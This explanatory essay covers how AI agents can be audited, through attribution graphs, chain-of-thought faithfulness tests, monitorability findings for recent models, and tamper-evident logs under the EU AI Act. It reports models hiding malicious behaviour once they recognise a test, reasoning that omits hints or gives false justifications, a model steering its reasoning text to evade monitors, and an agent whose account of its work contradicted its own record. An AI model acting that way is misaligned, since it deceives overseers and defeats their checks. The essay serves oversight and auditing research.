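People add such labels afterwards as interpretations, and even experts get them wrong. When Ameisen and colleagues labelled arithmetic features from examples of ordinary text, they labelled one "the sum ends in 5" when it stood for the narrower case of "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They discovered the error by testing the features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No comparable list of test cases exists for "harmful request" or "the user is lying", so mistakes in those labels would be much harder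 to find. They also grouped under "Michael Jordan" a feature that responded more strongly to the word "synergy".

### Decisions that take many steps

An attribution graph explains one token (a word or part of a word), given everything that came before it. An agent that fixes a software fault might take 40 steps and write 250 tokens at each, which would require 10,000 graphs. The reason for its final action may also lie in an earlier step. For example, the agent might delete a file because a search tool wrongly reported that the file was a duplicate. A graph of the word "delete" could lead back to that report in the prompt, but it would not explain why the agent chose that search or why the tool made the error.

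The evidence for attribution graphs comes mostly from much simpler tasks. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a forum post that proposes a way to automate the labelling, limits its claims to short factual prompts on a model with 2 billion parameters and does not extend them to long chains of thought or adversarial inputs. An auditor would need to combine the graphs for separate words with a record of what the agent read and did, and the studies described here do not show how to turn these into one explanation of a decision.

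### What a partial account can check

A partial explanation can be enough for an auditor to support a limited claim, such as that a particular concept was active and that changing it altered the answer. Ameisen and colleagues found useful structure in their graphs despite imperfect labels and error terms, and confirmed much of it by changing the original model.

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens in this way to audit models for safety. During some evaluations, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens, which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers removed those representations, the model sometimes showed malicious behaviour that it had previously concealed. They had therefore found, without a full map of the model, that its good behaviour in those evaluations depended partly on recognising the test. An auditor who saw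 only the model's answers could have trusted it too much.

Removing a representation also puts the network into a state it might never reach by itself, so an auditor cannot infer from the result how often the model would misbehave in real use. The result is still a good reason to build a more realistic test.

Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on two models that developers had trained to misbehave. In a model trained to exploit biases in the systems that scored it, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". In a model that tended to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". The lens requires a model's parameters but not its training data, whereas the successful teams in Marks and colleagues' auditing experiment had both. However, Gurnee and colleagues already knew what was wrong with these two models, so they could recognise the important words more easily than an auditor who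 had to pick them out of a long list. A list without suspicious words would not rule out a problem either, because the line-width experiment shows that information can affect a model's behaviour without appearing in the lens.

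## Can a written explanation stand in for the model?

While an agent is working, operators are more likely to read a few sentences about what it is doing than to study an attribution graph or a table of probabilities. Those sentences may come from an LLM explainer, which is a language model that describes another agent's decisions, or from the agent's own chain of thought if it is itself a language model. If the agent has an explicit model, an inspector can check the LLM explainer's sentences against it. A chain of thought usually has no such model behind it, so researchers have to test it by experiment.

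### An explainer for the electricity grid

Raval and colleagues attached an LLM explainer to their active inference agent, which tracks German electricity demand and adjusts generation by up to 5 megawatts (MW) each hour. The agent's belief covers the level, trend and volatility of demand, and anyone can read its best estimate and uncertainty at any step. The researchers trained the agent on data from 2015 to 2018 and ran it on 200 hours from 2019 and 2020.

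At each step, a program gives the explainer the agent's previous belief, the new demand reading, the updated belief, a forecast for the next hour, the gap between that forecast and the agent's expectation, and the action (increase, decrease or hold). The explainer's instructions are to write one sentence on why the agent chose the action and what it means for the grid, focusing on practical implications, "not the math". GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a version of Gemini each served as the explainer.

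The prompt leaves out expected free energy, the score the agent gave each possible action, so the explainer had to guess the reason for each choice. An explainer for the factory agent would also have to guess if it received only the agent's probability of a fault, 0.47, and its decision to run the machine. It might write that the agent expected the machine to work, and miss the value the agent placed on finding out whether there was a fault.

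One experiment added 600 MW to every demand reading for ten steps. The agent weighs each reading against what it already expects, so its belief rose by less than that, peaking at 490 MW above its proper value, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. The three explainers wrote 30 explanations during those steps, and none named a discrepancy, questioned the readings or recommended a check. At the last step, when the reading was 52,780 MW and the true figure was 52,180 MW, GPT-4o described the agent's increase in generation as "a routine response to a near-term demand uptick".

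That sentence was wrong about the grid but matched the agent's belief. An inspector who checked it against the agent's log would have found the same false readings. To find the error, the inspector would have needed a second source of demand data.

Raval and colleagues chose 600 MW because it is about 1.5 times the agent's usual error of 403 MW. They tested no other shift size and didn't compare the explainers with a simple statistical detector, so they can't tell whether the explainers missed something they should have caught. A rough calculation suggests that a single reading is weak evidence of such a shift. Suppose a detector compares readings with an independent forecast whose errors also average 403 MW, are normally distributed and don't depend on each other. With an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, it will detect a 600 MW shift about 4% of the time from a single reading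 and about 78% of the time from the average of ten. The explainers were given one step at a time, so the system's design may be more at fault than the language models.

### Justifying the wrong action

The researchers also collected 20 cases for each explainer in which the agent had chosen a wrong action. They counted an action as wrong if it went against the next change in demand and the agent's next-best action would have gone the other way. These actions did no measurable harm, since 5 MW is negligible on a grid of 50,000 MW. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of the 20 wrong actions (95% confidence interval 58% to 92%), and Gemini justified 19 (76% to 99%). With so few cases, the differences between the explainers mean little.

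In one case the latest demand reading was 49,840 MW, the forecast was 50,210 MW, and the agent cut generation. Claude 3 Opus explained that the agent was anticipating "a softer next-hour load", although the forecast in its prompt was higher than the reading. Demand then rose to 50,920 MW. Raval and colleagues write that the explanations got the direction of the forecast right and failed only in judging the action, but this example does not fit that description well.

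Their definition of a wrong action is also puzzling, because it gives the next-best action a lower expected free energy than the chosen one, yet the agent should always choose the action with the lowest. Either the agent sometimes doesn't choose the action it ranks best, or the definition contains a mistake. The researchers wrote the definition down after the experiment, and their records don't show how they picked the cases from a period of about eight days. The rate of 80% to 95% may therefore not hold for other wrong actions.

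The prompt could account for much of the result. Asking why the agent chose an action implies that it had a reason, and for these cases the researchers added to the prompt that the choice was deliberate, so a language model that supplies a justification is doing what it was asked. Raval and colleagues reply that real deployments use prompts like this one, but they did not try a neutral question, such as whether the action fitted the agent's belief. The explainers were also unreliable on ordinary steps, where GPT-4o scored 66% for quality and Claude 3 Opus 78%.

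All three language models were several generations old by late 2026. No human operators took part, so we don't know whether these explanations would have misled anyone. Raval and colleagues also found that text planted in the agent's incoming data could influence what the explainers wrote.

The study is still a useful warning about how people deploy explainers. The agent's belief, uncertainty and scores were all open to inspection, which Albarracin and colleagues claim is the advantage of explicit models, but the operator in this design reads only a sentence that draws on some of them.

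### Testing a chain of thought

A language model processes its own chain of thought when it writes an answer, so the text can be part of the computation. Other influences can shape the answer without appearing in the text. Researchers test for this by altering the input or the reasoning, then checking whether the answer and the text change together.

Researchers alter the input by asking the same question with and without a hint. Suppose a language model controls a factory machine and decides to stop it after an alarm. The researcher then adds a hint, a note that the previous shift ran the machine without trouble, and the model decides to run it. If this happens consistently over repeated trials, the note made the difference. The faithfulness score is the share of such cases in which the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

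A researcher can test whether a language model uses a step in its written reasoning by changing or deleting that step and letting the model finish. If the answer changes accordingly, it depended on that step. If the answer stays the same, the step may have had no effect on it, or the model may have corrected the error.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in a Brazilian magazine, describes a 2025 Anthropic experiment that gave language models hints. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

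Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them. In the factory, the language model might write that a machine that ran all night is probably in good condition, using the note without citing it. For some models, Exame reports, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that the hint test had rejected. The 25% and 39% are therefore better read as how often the models disclosed the hint than as the share of their reasoning that was genuine.

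Other tests give a wide range of results. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) summarises several of them:

- Young (2026) tested 12 models with openly available parameters and found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. How developers had trained a model predicted its rate better than its size did.
- Training that rewards only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without reducing accuracy.
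- When researchers corrupted individual steps, the effect on the answer vanished 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning.

The last result suggests that a language model's answer may be fixed well before its chain of thought ends. An auditor who reads only the final lines could then be reading the part that influenced the answer least.

### How well can monitors read the newest models?

An auditor may not need a written explanation to include every cause. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A chain of thought that leaves out a hint could still show that an agent is about to delete the wrong files.

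*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposes two measures, both scored by a language model. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Several leading models scored highly on difficult tasks, though the researchers caution that the method doesn't test models that are trying to evade monitoring. A high coverage score also doesn't show that the model reached its answer through the written reasoning, because it could have reached the answer another way and still written out a complete argument for it.

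A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial fall in monitorability for the company's new flagship model, Astra. In each test, Astra performed a task, and a second language model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done. The monitor saw only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or both. The questions were about whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer, which steps Astra had taken, or whether its output had a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task.

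In its basic form, the score is the share of true cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better overall than those limited to actions. But Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote little or nothing. The gap largely closed in several tests when OpenAI compared longer texts of equal length. It remained in two tests because a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers while the reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". In one of these, which involved patients' opinions in health questions, Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence of those opinions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did,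 so Astra's reasoning was not always more revealing than its final answers.

Monitoring is getting harder partly because models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. AISI estimated that Astra could solve competition mathematics problems this way that would take a strong student about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, but warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. AISI's later report put the figure at about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 for earlier models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

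The other is the model's control over the text. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. For texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When told to think about something else, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered a history question correctly. Six months earlier, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. AISI also found that Astra had more control, but less so over long stretches of reasoning.

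OpenAI said in September that it was still investigating why Astra's control had increased, but was fairly confident that it had not directly rewarded the model for the content of its reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the decline is too large for improved ability alone to explain. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) identified several causes. Models that predict text better before further training, and models with certain architectures, can do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase control. OpenAI expects monitoring through reasoning to become harder as models improve.

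It also calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. The Russian magazine Инк reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their text were no better at avoiding monitors. But AISI's overall assessment is similar to OpenAI's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI anticipated.

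The trend extends beyond OpenAI. Anthropic reported in June that its model Mythos 5 often reasons about how it will be graded but does not always write this down. It also said the model's reasoning text is somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. In November, OpenAI counted how often six models wrote that they suspected a test, and Exame gives rates of 57% to 84% on one evaluation. If some suspicions stay unwritten, as Anthropic found in its own models, such counts are too low.

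### Useful evidence, but an incomplete record

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that reading a model's reasoning is worthwhile even though some misbehaviour will go unnoticed. They recommend using it alongside other methods and ask developers to consider how their design choices affect it. Their case is most persuasive for tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, such as a plan that needs pages of calculation. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitors, especially those that saw only its reasoning, but OpenAI found no sign that it could use unrelated text to hide reasoning that a task required.

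*Astra is hard to monitor* replies that the reasoning a task requires may look innocent. Suppose an agent that orders parts for the factory favours one supplier for a bad reason. It may have to write down prices and delivery dates to produce a workable order, but it doesn't have to explain why it prefers that supplier. The text would be necessary for the decision but omit its cause. If AISI's estimates are right, the range of tasks that require any writing is also shrinking.

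A monitor can miss more violations when it also reads the agent's reasoning. In an AISI simulation described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The published account doesn't give the number of records or explain the increase. The two models are closely related and may share blind spots, so a different monitor might have done better. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, also reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue.

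Other experiments that Exame mentions found the opposite: the reasoning exposed problems that the actions alone had not. Both results are plausible, because the reasoning gives the monitor more information but also includes the agent's case for its actions. As a precaution, the monitor could judge the actions first, then use the reasoning only to add suspicions, not to remove them, though this would probably raise more false alarms.

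An auditor should therefore give more weight to what a chain of thought reveals than to what it leaves out. If an agent writes that it will bypass a check and then does so, the text is strong evidence. Investigators have already used reasoning text this way after an incident. If the text contains nothing suspicious, the auditor learns much less, especially about a newer model. An agent's later account to its user deserves even less trust. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an agent whose account of its work conflicted with its own record, and OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for the behaviour.

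### Checking a sentence against a logged number

If an agent has an explicit model, a program can check an explanation before anyone reads it. Suppose an explainer writes that the factory agent ran the machine because it put the chance of a fault at only 0.47. The program can confirm the number in the log, then raise it to 0.90 and recalculate. The probability of running falls sharply, so the belief mattered. The program can also reject the explanation that the agent ran the machine because it preferred the likely outcomes, by looking up the preference term in the score and finding that it favoured stopping.

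Raval and colleagues propose a similar check, in which the explainer must compare the chosen action with the next-best one and state the trade-off. They would test this check first, to see whether it also helps with false readings and planted text. The explainer in their system would need the scores, because without them it could invent the trade-off as easily as it invented the reason. They also suggest asking whether the action was justified instead of why the agent chose it, giving the explainer several recent steps, and supplying a second estimate of demand.

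Raval and colleagues tested none of these remedies. They say a proper test should try at least two of them on the same wrong actions and also count false alarms on correct actions. Otherwise, an explainer that flagged every action would look successful.

A language model has no logged score for the action it didn't take. An auditor can check the model's statements about what it did against the record of its actions, but needs an experiment to check its statements about why it acted.

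| Claim in the text | What to compare it with | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| "Demand rose" | A second source of demand data | Proposed by Raval and colleagues, not tested |
| "This was the best action" | The score of the next-best action | Proposed by Raval and colleagues, not tested |
| "I decided on the evidence", with no mention of a hint | The answer without the hint | Yes, on many language models |
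| "This step led to my answer" | The answer after changing the step | Yes, on language models with open parameters |
| "I stayed within my instructions" | The record of actions | Yes, with mixed results when the monitor also reads the reasoning |

The tests on hints and steps have mostly used short-answer questions, which researchers can ask hundreds of times. An agent's decision to delete a file happens once, after a long series of searches and messages. To find out whether one of those messages caused it, an investigator would have to restore everything the agent had read, remove the message, and rerun the decision many times.

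## What must an audit log record?

Whoever designs an audit log has to decide what to keep before anyone knows which decisions people will dispute.

### Two entries for the same decision

Suppose the factory's owner tries two agents on the same machine. One is the explicit-model agent, whose choice an inspector can work out by hand. The other is a language model that reads messages and operates the machine through a software tool. The alarm sounds, each agent runs the machine, and the machine breaks down. A good log would contain these entries:

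| Field | Explicit-model agent | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Alarm sounds | Full instructions, earlier messages and the alarm message |
| Retrieved material | None | Maintenance note: "ran all night without trouble" |
| Version | Probability tables, scoring formula, precision of 1 | Model version, sampling settings, list of tools |
| Belief in a fault | 0.10 before the alarm, 0.47 after | No such field |
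| Score for running | Preference −2.25, information 0.69, *G* = 1.56 | No such field |
| Score for stopping | Preference −1.97, information 0, *G* = 1.97 | No such field |
| Probability of running, and random draw | 0.60 and 0.37 | Word probabilities and random seed, if the provider supplies them |
| Reasoning text | None | "The machine ran all night, so the alarm is probably false" |
| Action | Run | Call to the tool "run machine", with machine 14 and normal speed as arguments |
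| Approval | None requested | None requested |
| Result | Breakdown | The tool's reply, which reports a breakdown |

An inspector can recompute the first decision from the input, the earlier belief, the version and the random draw. The agent runs the machine whenever the draw is below the probability of running, and 0.37 is below 0.60. The other numbers are redundant, but they provide a check. If the inspector calculates a belief other than 0.47, the software has an error or used different tables from those in the log. The log should store these numbers in full because rounding can make a correct decision look wrong. The exact probability of running is 0.5997, so a draw of 0.5998 would make the agent stop, but an inspector who saw the probability rounded to 0.60 would conclude that it should have run.

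The draw also lets the inspector work out what the agent would have done on this occasion under different settings. If the agent had placed no value on information, its probability of running the machine would have been 0.43, which is still above the draw of 0.37, so it would have run the machine anyway. If the designer had lowered the preference for a breakdown to 0.001, the probability would have been 0.34 and the agent would have stopped. Without the draw, the inspector could say only that each change made running less likely.

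Recorded draws can also help expose the vendor whose old controller ignores the displayed tables. The controller runs the machine after 60% of alarms, as the tables imply, but its action will match the one implied by the draw only 52% of the time, so the chance of 20 matches in a row is about two in a million. This check works only if the vendor commits to the sequence of draws in advance, because otherwise its software could generate a draw to fit each action afterwards.

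The second entry has no belief or scores because the language model has no labelled variables for them. If the model writes that the chance of a fault is 30%, that number belongs under reasoning text. An operator could save the network's internal activity instead. For a network with 80 layers of 8,192 numbers, this would take about 13 gigabytes for a task of 10,000 tokens, and none of the numbers would have a label. Operators gain little by saving them all, because anyone with the model's parameters and the exact text can regenerate them, apart from small rounding differences.

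### What replay can restore

The second entry lets an investigator rerun the agent from the same position and vary what it reads. Suppose the agent runs the machine in 70 of 100 replays with the maintenance note and in 20 of 100 without it. If these rates are exact, at most 20 of the 70 decisions to run would have happened without the note, so at least 50 depended on it. The investigator still can't tell whether the original decision depended on the note.

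Replaying a decision requires the same model, which the provider may have retired. Even the same model with the same settings can produce different text, because servers process requests in varying groups, which causes small rounding differences that sometimes change a word. Logging the seed is therefore less useful for a hosted language model than logging the random draw is for the explicit-model agent.

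The investigator also has to supply the tools' replies from the log, because a live search could return different pages and a live call to "run machine" would start a real machine. But if the agent takes a new step during the replay, such as asking for the machine's temperature, the log contains no reply. The investigator then has to invent a plausible one or stop the replay. Such new steps are more likely in longer tasks.

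### Five conditions for a verdict

*Auditable Agents* sets out five conditions that an auditor needs to reach a verdict on an agent's conduct. Its main example is a company's agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient complains that the email disclosed information it shouldn't have.

The auditor first needs a record of the agent's **actions**, with enough detail to reconstruct them. The paper measures coverage, the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and fidelity, the share of necessary fields recorded for those actions. If the agent took ten relevant actions and the log has nine of them, each with two of its four necessary fields, coverage is 0.9 and fidelity is 0.5. A log may have perfect coverage and still be almost useless if it records a database query without its arguments or results.

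The second condition is that the log **covers the whole run**. If a filter blocks the agent's first email, the agent rewords it, and a person approves the second version, an auditor who sees only the final email can't tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way round the filter. The paper measures both the number of stages missing from a log and their total length, since one missing stage could be a single step or a thousand. It leaves open how to distinguish a stage that never happened from one that nobody recorded.

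The third is that the **rules are checkable** from the log. The fourth is **attribution**, the ability to trace an action back through everyone and everything involved. Suppose one agent passes a task to another, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. A log of that call alone leaves out who started the task and who chose the add-on.

The last is **integrity**, which the paper grades from 0 to 3. Anyone can alter a level 0 log without detection. Level 1 allows only additions, level 2 links the entries by hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures.

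A log can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the others. The paper calls a run auditable if every measure reaches a threshold, but it gives no guidance on where to set the thresholds. Two companies could therefore both call their agents auditable while keeping very different logs.

### How one missing field can prevent a verdict

Suppose an agent may email customer data only after a person approves, and its log has fields for the recipient, content and time, but none for approval. On Monday a supervisor approves an email and the agent sends it. On Tuesday the agent sends the same email to the same person at the same time of day, without approval.

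The two entries are identical except for the date, although the agent followed the rule on Monday and broke it on Tuesday. An auditor who judges by the log alone has to give both days the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them. Millions more entries in the same format would not help, because none would record the approval.

*Auditable Agents* reaches this result almost by definition, because it treats a rule as decidable only if the log contains every field the rule requires. This condition is slightly too strict. If the email contained no customer data, the agent complied whether or not anyone approved. A missing field prevents a verdict only when at least two possible histories fit the log and the rule gives different verdicts for them. An empty field can also prevent a verdict, since it may mean that nobody approved or that the software failed to record the approval. The factory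 log therefore has "none requested" instead of a blank.

The argument also affects which rules an owner should write. The rule "Do not run a machine that is more likely faulty than sound, in the agent's own estimate" is easy to check for the explicit-model agent. The language-model agent has no labelled estimate, so no extra log field would make the rule checkable for it. The rule "Do not run a machine within ten minutes of an alarm without approval" is checkable for both agents.

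Some rules remain hard to check even with a complete log. A program can check whether an approval came before an email, but it can't so easily determine whether the email could identify a customer, because that depends on what else the recipient knows. *Auditable Agents* limits its measures to rules a machine can check and lists the others as an open problem.

### Does a complete record of actions explain them?

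*Auditable Agents* considers interpretability as a sixth condition but concludes that the fidelity of action records largely covers it. However, the paper defines fidelity by the fields needed to reconstruct an action's effect on the outside world. For the language-model agent in the factory, the tool's name, arguments, result and time would probably be enough for a perfect score. None of these would show that the agent had read the maintenance note, or that it had considered calling a technician and decided against it.

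The guidance that AI safety researchers drew up after meeting in Singapore in May 2026 goes further. It recommends that developers log an agent's rejected plans, how it divided up its goal, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. A log could omit all of this and still have perfect fidelity. Covering the whole run would capture some rejected plans, such as the email that the filter blocked, but not plans that the agent dropped before trying them. The paper's claim therefore holds for recording what an agent did, but not for explaining why it did it.

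The Singapore guidance calls for more than a language-model agent's log can reliably supply. An explicit-model agent's log lists each rejected plan as a row with a score, but a language-model agent's log can contain only the rejected plans that the model wrote down. Software also cannot directly record the influence of a retrieved note. It can store the note and its place in the agent's input, so that an investigator can estimate the influence by replay.

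Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, take the opposite approach and leave reasoning text out of the log altogether. They object that it varies between models and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that providers may forbid customers to log it. They record eight things about each event:

- the action that the model proposed
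- the automatic rules that checked it, with their verdicts
- any human approval, including what the approver saw
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the material that the agent had retrieved
- the versions of the software involved
- the agent, if any, that delegated the task

This is a sensible list for establishing what an agent did. For example, recording the proposed action separately from the command that ran would show that the language model proposed normal speed but a faulty tool started the machine at full speed. But leaving out the reasoning text discards any incriminating statements in it. If the contract allows it, an operator could keep the text encrypted in a separate store and put only its hash in the log, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do with other sensitive content.

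### Detecting later changes

A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text gives a completely different string, and finding another text with the same string is practically impossible. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers its own content and the hash of the entry before it. Here is a three-entry log, with invented hashes cut to three characters:

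| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alarm sounds on machine 14 | 000 | 7c1 |
| 2 | Agent runs machine 14, no approval requested | 7c1 | e40 |
| 3 | Machine 14 breaks down | e40 | 9ab |

Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to read "supervisor approved". The new text has a different hash, say 52d, which doesn't match the e40 in the log. If the culprit replaces e40 with 52d, entry 3 still gives e40 as the previous hash. The culprit can then recalculate entry 3 as well, which makes the chain consistent again but changes its final hash from 9ab to, say, 31f. Only someone who kept a copy of 9ab elsewhere can see that the log has changed. In *AuditWeave*, Nakrani (2026) acknowledges this weakness in a small software library that keeps such logs.

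A digital signature makes the last step harder. The logging system signs each hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A hacker who can edit the log but doesn't have the secret key can't sign 31f. The factory's owner has the key and can sign it, so signatures protect the owner from a hacker better than they protect a customer from the owner.

An auditor also cannot detect deletions from the end of a plain chain, because removing entry 3 leaves a valid chain of two entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues solve this by sealing the log in batches of, for example, 100 events. Their software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, called the root. Changing any entry changes the root, and an auditor needs only about seven hashes to confirm that an entry belongs to the batch. Events are still at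 risk until their batch is sealed, and a batch takes 100 seconds to fill at one event per second.

An operator could also keep two logs from the start, showing the regulator one that includes an approval and the insurer one that doesn't. Both logs would pass every check described so far. To prevent this, Bindschaedler and colleagues publish each root on a public blockchain, where the operator can't replace it. They estimate that this costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a secondary network, or $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. They accept that if the parties already trust the same timestamping service, sending the roots there may be cheaper and simpler, but they didn't test it.

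### Entries that were false or missing from the start

Hashes and signatures show that an entry hasn't changed since the software wrote it, but not that the entry was true. If the software wrote "supervisor approved" when nobody had approved, the entry's hash would still be valid.

Missing entries are just as hard to detect. Suppose the agent starts the machine through a maintenance connection that the recorder doesn't monitor. The log then shows the alarm followed directly by the breakdown, with no break in the hashes or the numbering, because the recorder numbers only the events it receives. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this as a limit of their system, and add that nobody can trust what the recorder writes after an attacker takes control of the computer.

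Software that sits between the agent and its tools should write the log, so that the agent can't write its own entries. An auditor also needs a record from another source to check the log against. If the log contains 40 starts and the machine's own counter shows 41, the log is missing one, even if its hashes are valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder's gateway on protected hardware that can prove which code it is running. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they leave it to future work.

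### Costs and tests

Tamper-evident logging takes little time compared with running the agents it records. *Auditable Agents* reports on Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, applies the owner's rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. The table gives the median time per event, except for AuditWeave, for which it gives the average.

| System | What the time covers | Time per event | Test of tamper detection |
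|---|---|---|---|
| AuditWeave | Writing an entry and linking it by hash | 0.022 ms | Caught 2,000 of 2,000 changes |
| Agent Flight Recorder | Writing, linking, batching and signing | 0.048 ms | Caught every change at ten positions in the log |
| Aegis | Intercepting a call, checking the rules and writing a signed record | 8.3 ms | None reported |

The Aegis figure includes communication between programs and the rule check as well as signing, but it is still small compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a language model typically takes to respond. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder takes about 0.028 ms longer than a plain log. One event in a hundred takes about 30 ms, because the software has to seal a batch and sign the root. Checking a log is also quick. AuditWeave verified 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds.

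The perfect detection rates follow from the mathematics of hashing, so, as Nakrani says, such a test only confirms that the software does what its design requires. A chain alone can't reveal that its end is missing, so his test of 500 deletions must also have either left the last entry in place or used a known length. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tested a plain chain, it detected edits and deletions at nine of ten positions but missed them at the last.

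Their search test is more informative. They planted an attack in a simulated log and looked for the rule check that had examined the harmful action. A text search returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, while a search of the rule-check field returned only the correct entry. However, they wrote the questions themselves and compared their system with a very basic log. Most of their data was synthetic, and only 38 events came from real coding agents.

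*Auditable Agents* offers weaker evidence that today's agents lack adequate logs. A scan of six open-source projects produced 617 findings, 269 of them critical, but they concern security rather than logging, and some may be false alarms. When the researchers scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the same tool, the tool classified 615 of 680 findings as probably false, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design.

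The paper also tests what an auditor can recover when the log is gone. Its method hides a statistical pattern in each agent's text that later helps identify the author. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the method scored only 21% to 24% on a different measure, for identifying agents, though rival methods scored no more than 4%. Such methods can't recover an approval that nobody recorded.

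All the tools in *Auditable Agents* come from its own researchers, who acknowledge that they have not fully audited a deployed agent. The tests show that writing good logs adds little overhead, but not that an outside auditor can use one to reach the right verdict about a real incident.

### Storage, privacy and access

An entry in Agent Flight Recorder takes up 512 bytes, so 100,000 events need about 51 megabytes. Logs of language-model agents need more room because the agents' inputs grow as they work. If an agent takes 40 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to its input, saving the full input at every step would take 1.64 million tokens, while saving each piece once would take 80,000. The second method works only if the log also records which pieces were in the agent's input at each step, since many agents shorten or summarise earlier material.

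Much of that material may be confidential. AuditWeave can store a document's hash in place of the document, which lets an auditor confirm that a given file is the one the agent used. But if the company deletes the file, nobody can recover it from the hash or replay the decision. Hashes can also reveal short or predictable information. Someone who has the hash of an employee's name can hash every name on the staff list until one matches, unless the software mixed a secret random number into the name before hashing it.

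Agent Flight Recorder encrypts each event with its own key, so an operator can show an auditor three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest. The software derives these keys from a key for the whole batch, and that key from a master secret, so a court that obtains the batch key can read the whole batch. If a customer asks the company to erase an event, deleting that event's key doesn't erase the event, because the software can derive the key again. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that the operator has to destroy or replace the key material for the batch, but they don't claim that this satisfies European data-protection law. *Auditable Agents* also leaves the conflict between detailed logs and data protection unresolved.

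Access is a problem even when the log is complete. The owner of a language-model agent may have the tool calls, while the model's provider has the full reasoning text and an outside service has the record of what it did. Each may have reasons to withhold its part. A log is also a target for attackers because it holds passwords, personal details and company plans together. An operator should restrict who can read it and keep a copy that neither the agent nor its usual administrators can change.

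### What European law requires

The EU AI Act makes logs a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Three of its articles divide the work:

- **Article 12** requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and must help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use.
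- **Article 19** requires the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control. It must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- **Article 26** places the same duty on the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, for the logs under its control.

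Article 12 is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

None of the three articles requires a log to include the reasons behind a decision or to use hashes or signatures. A company could comply even if nobody could tell from its log why its agent rejected an applicant. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. If the agent rejects someone in January and the person complains in September, the log may already be gone, unless the company or another law set a longer period.

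These duties don't apply yet because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the high-risk deadlines moved to 2027 and 2028. The date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The date for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

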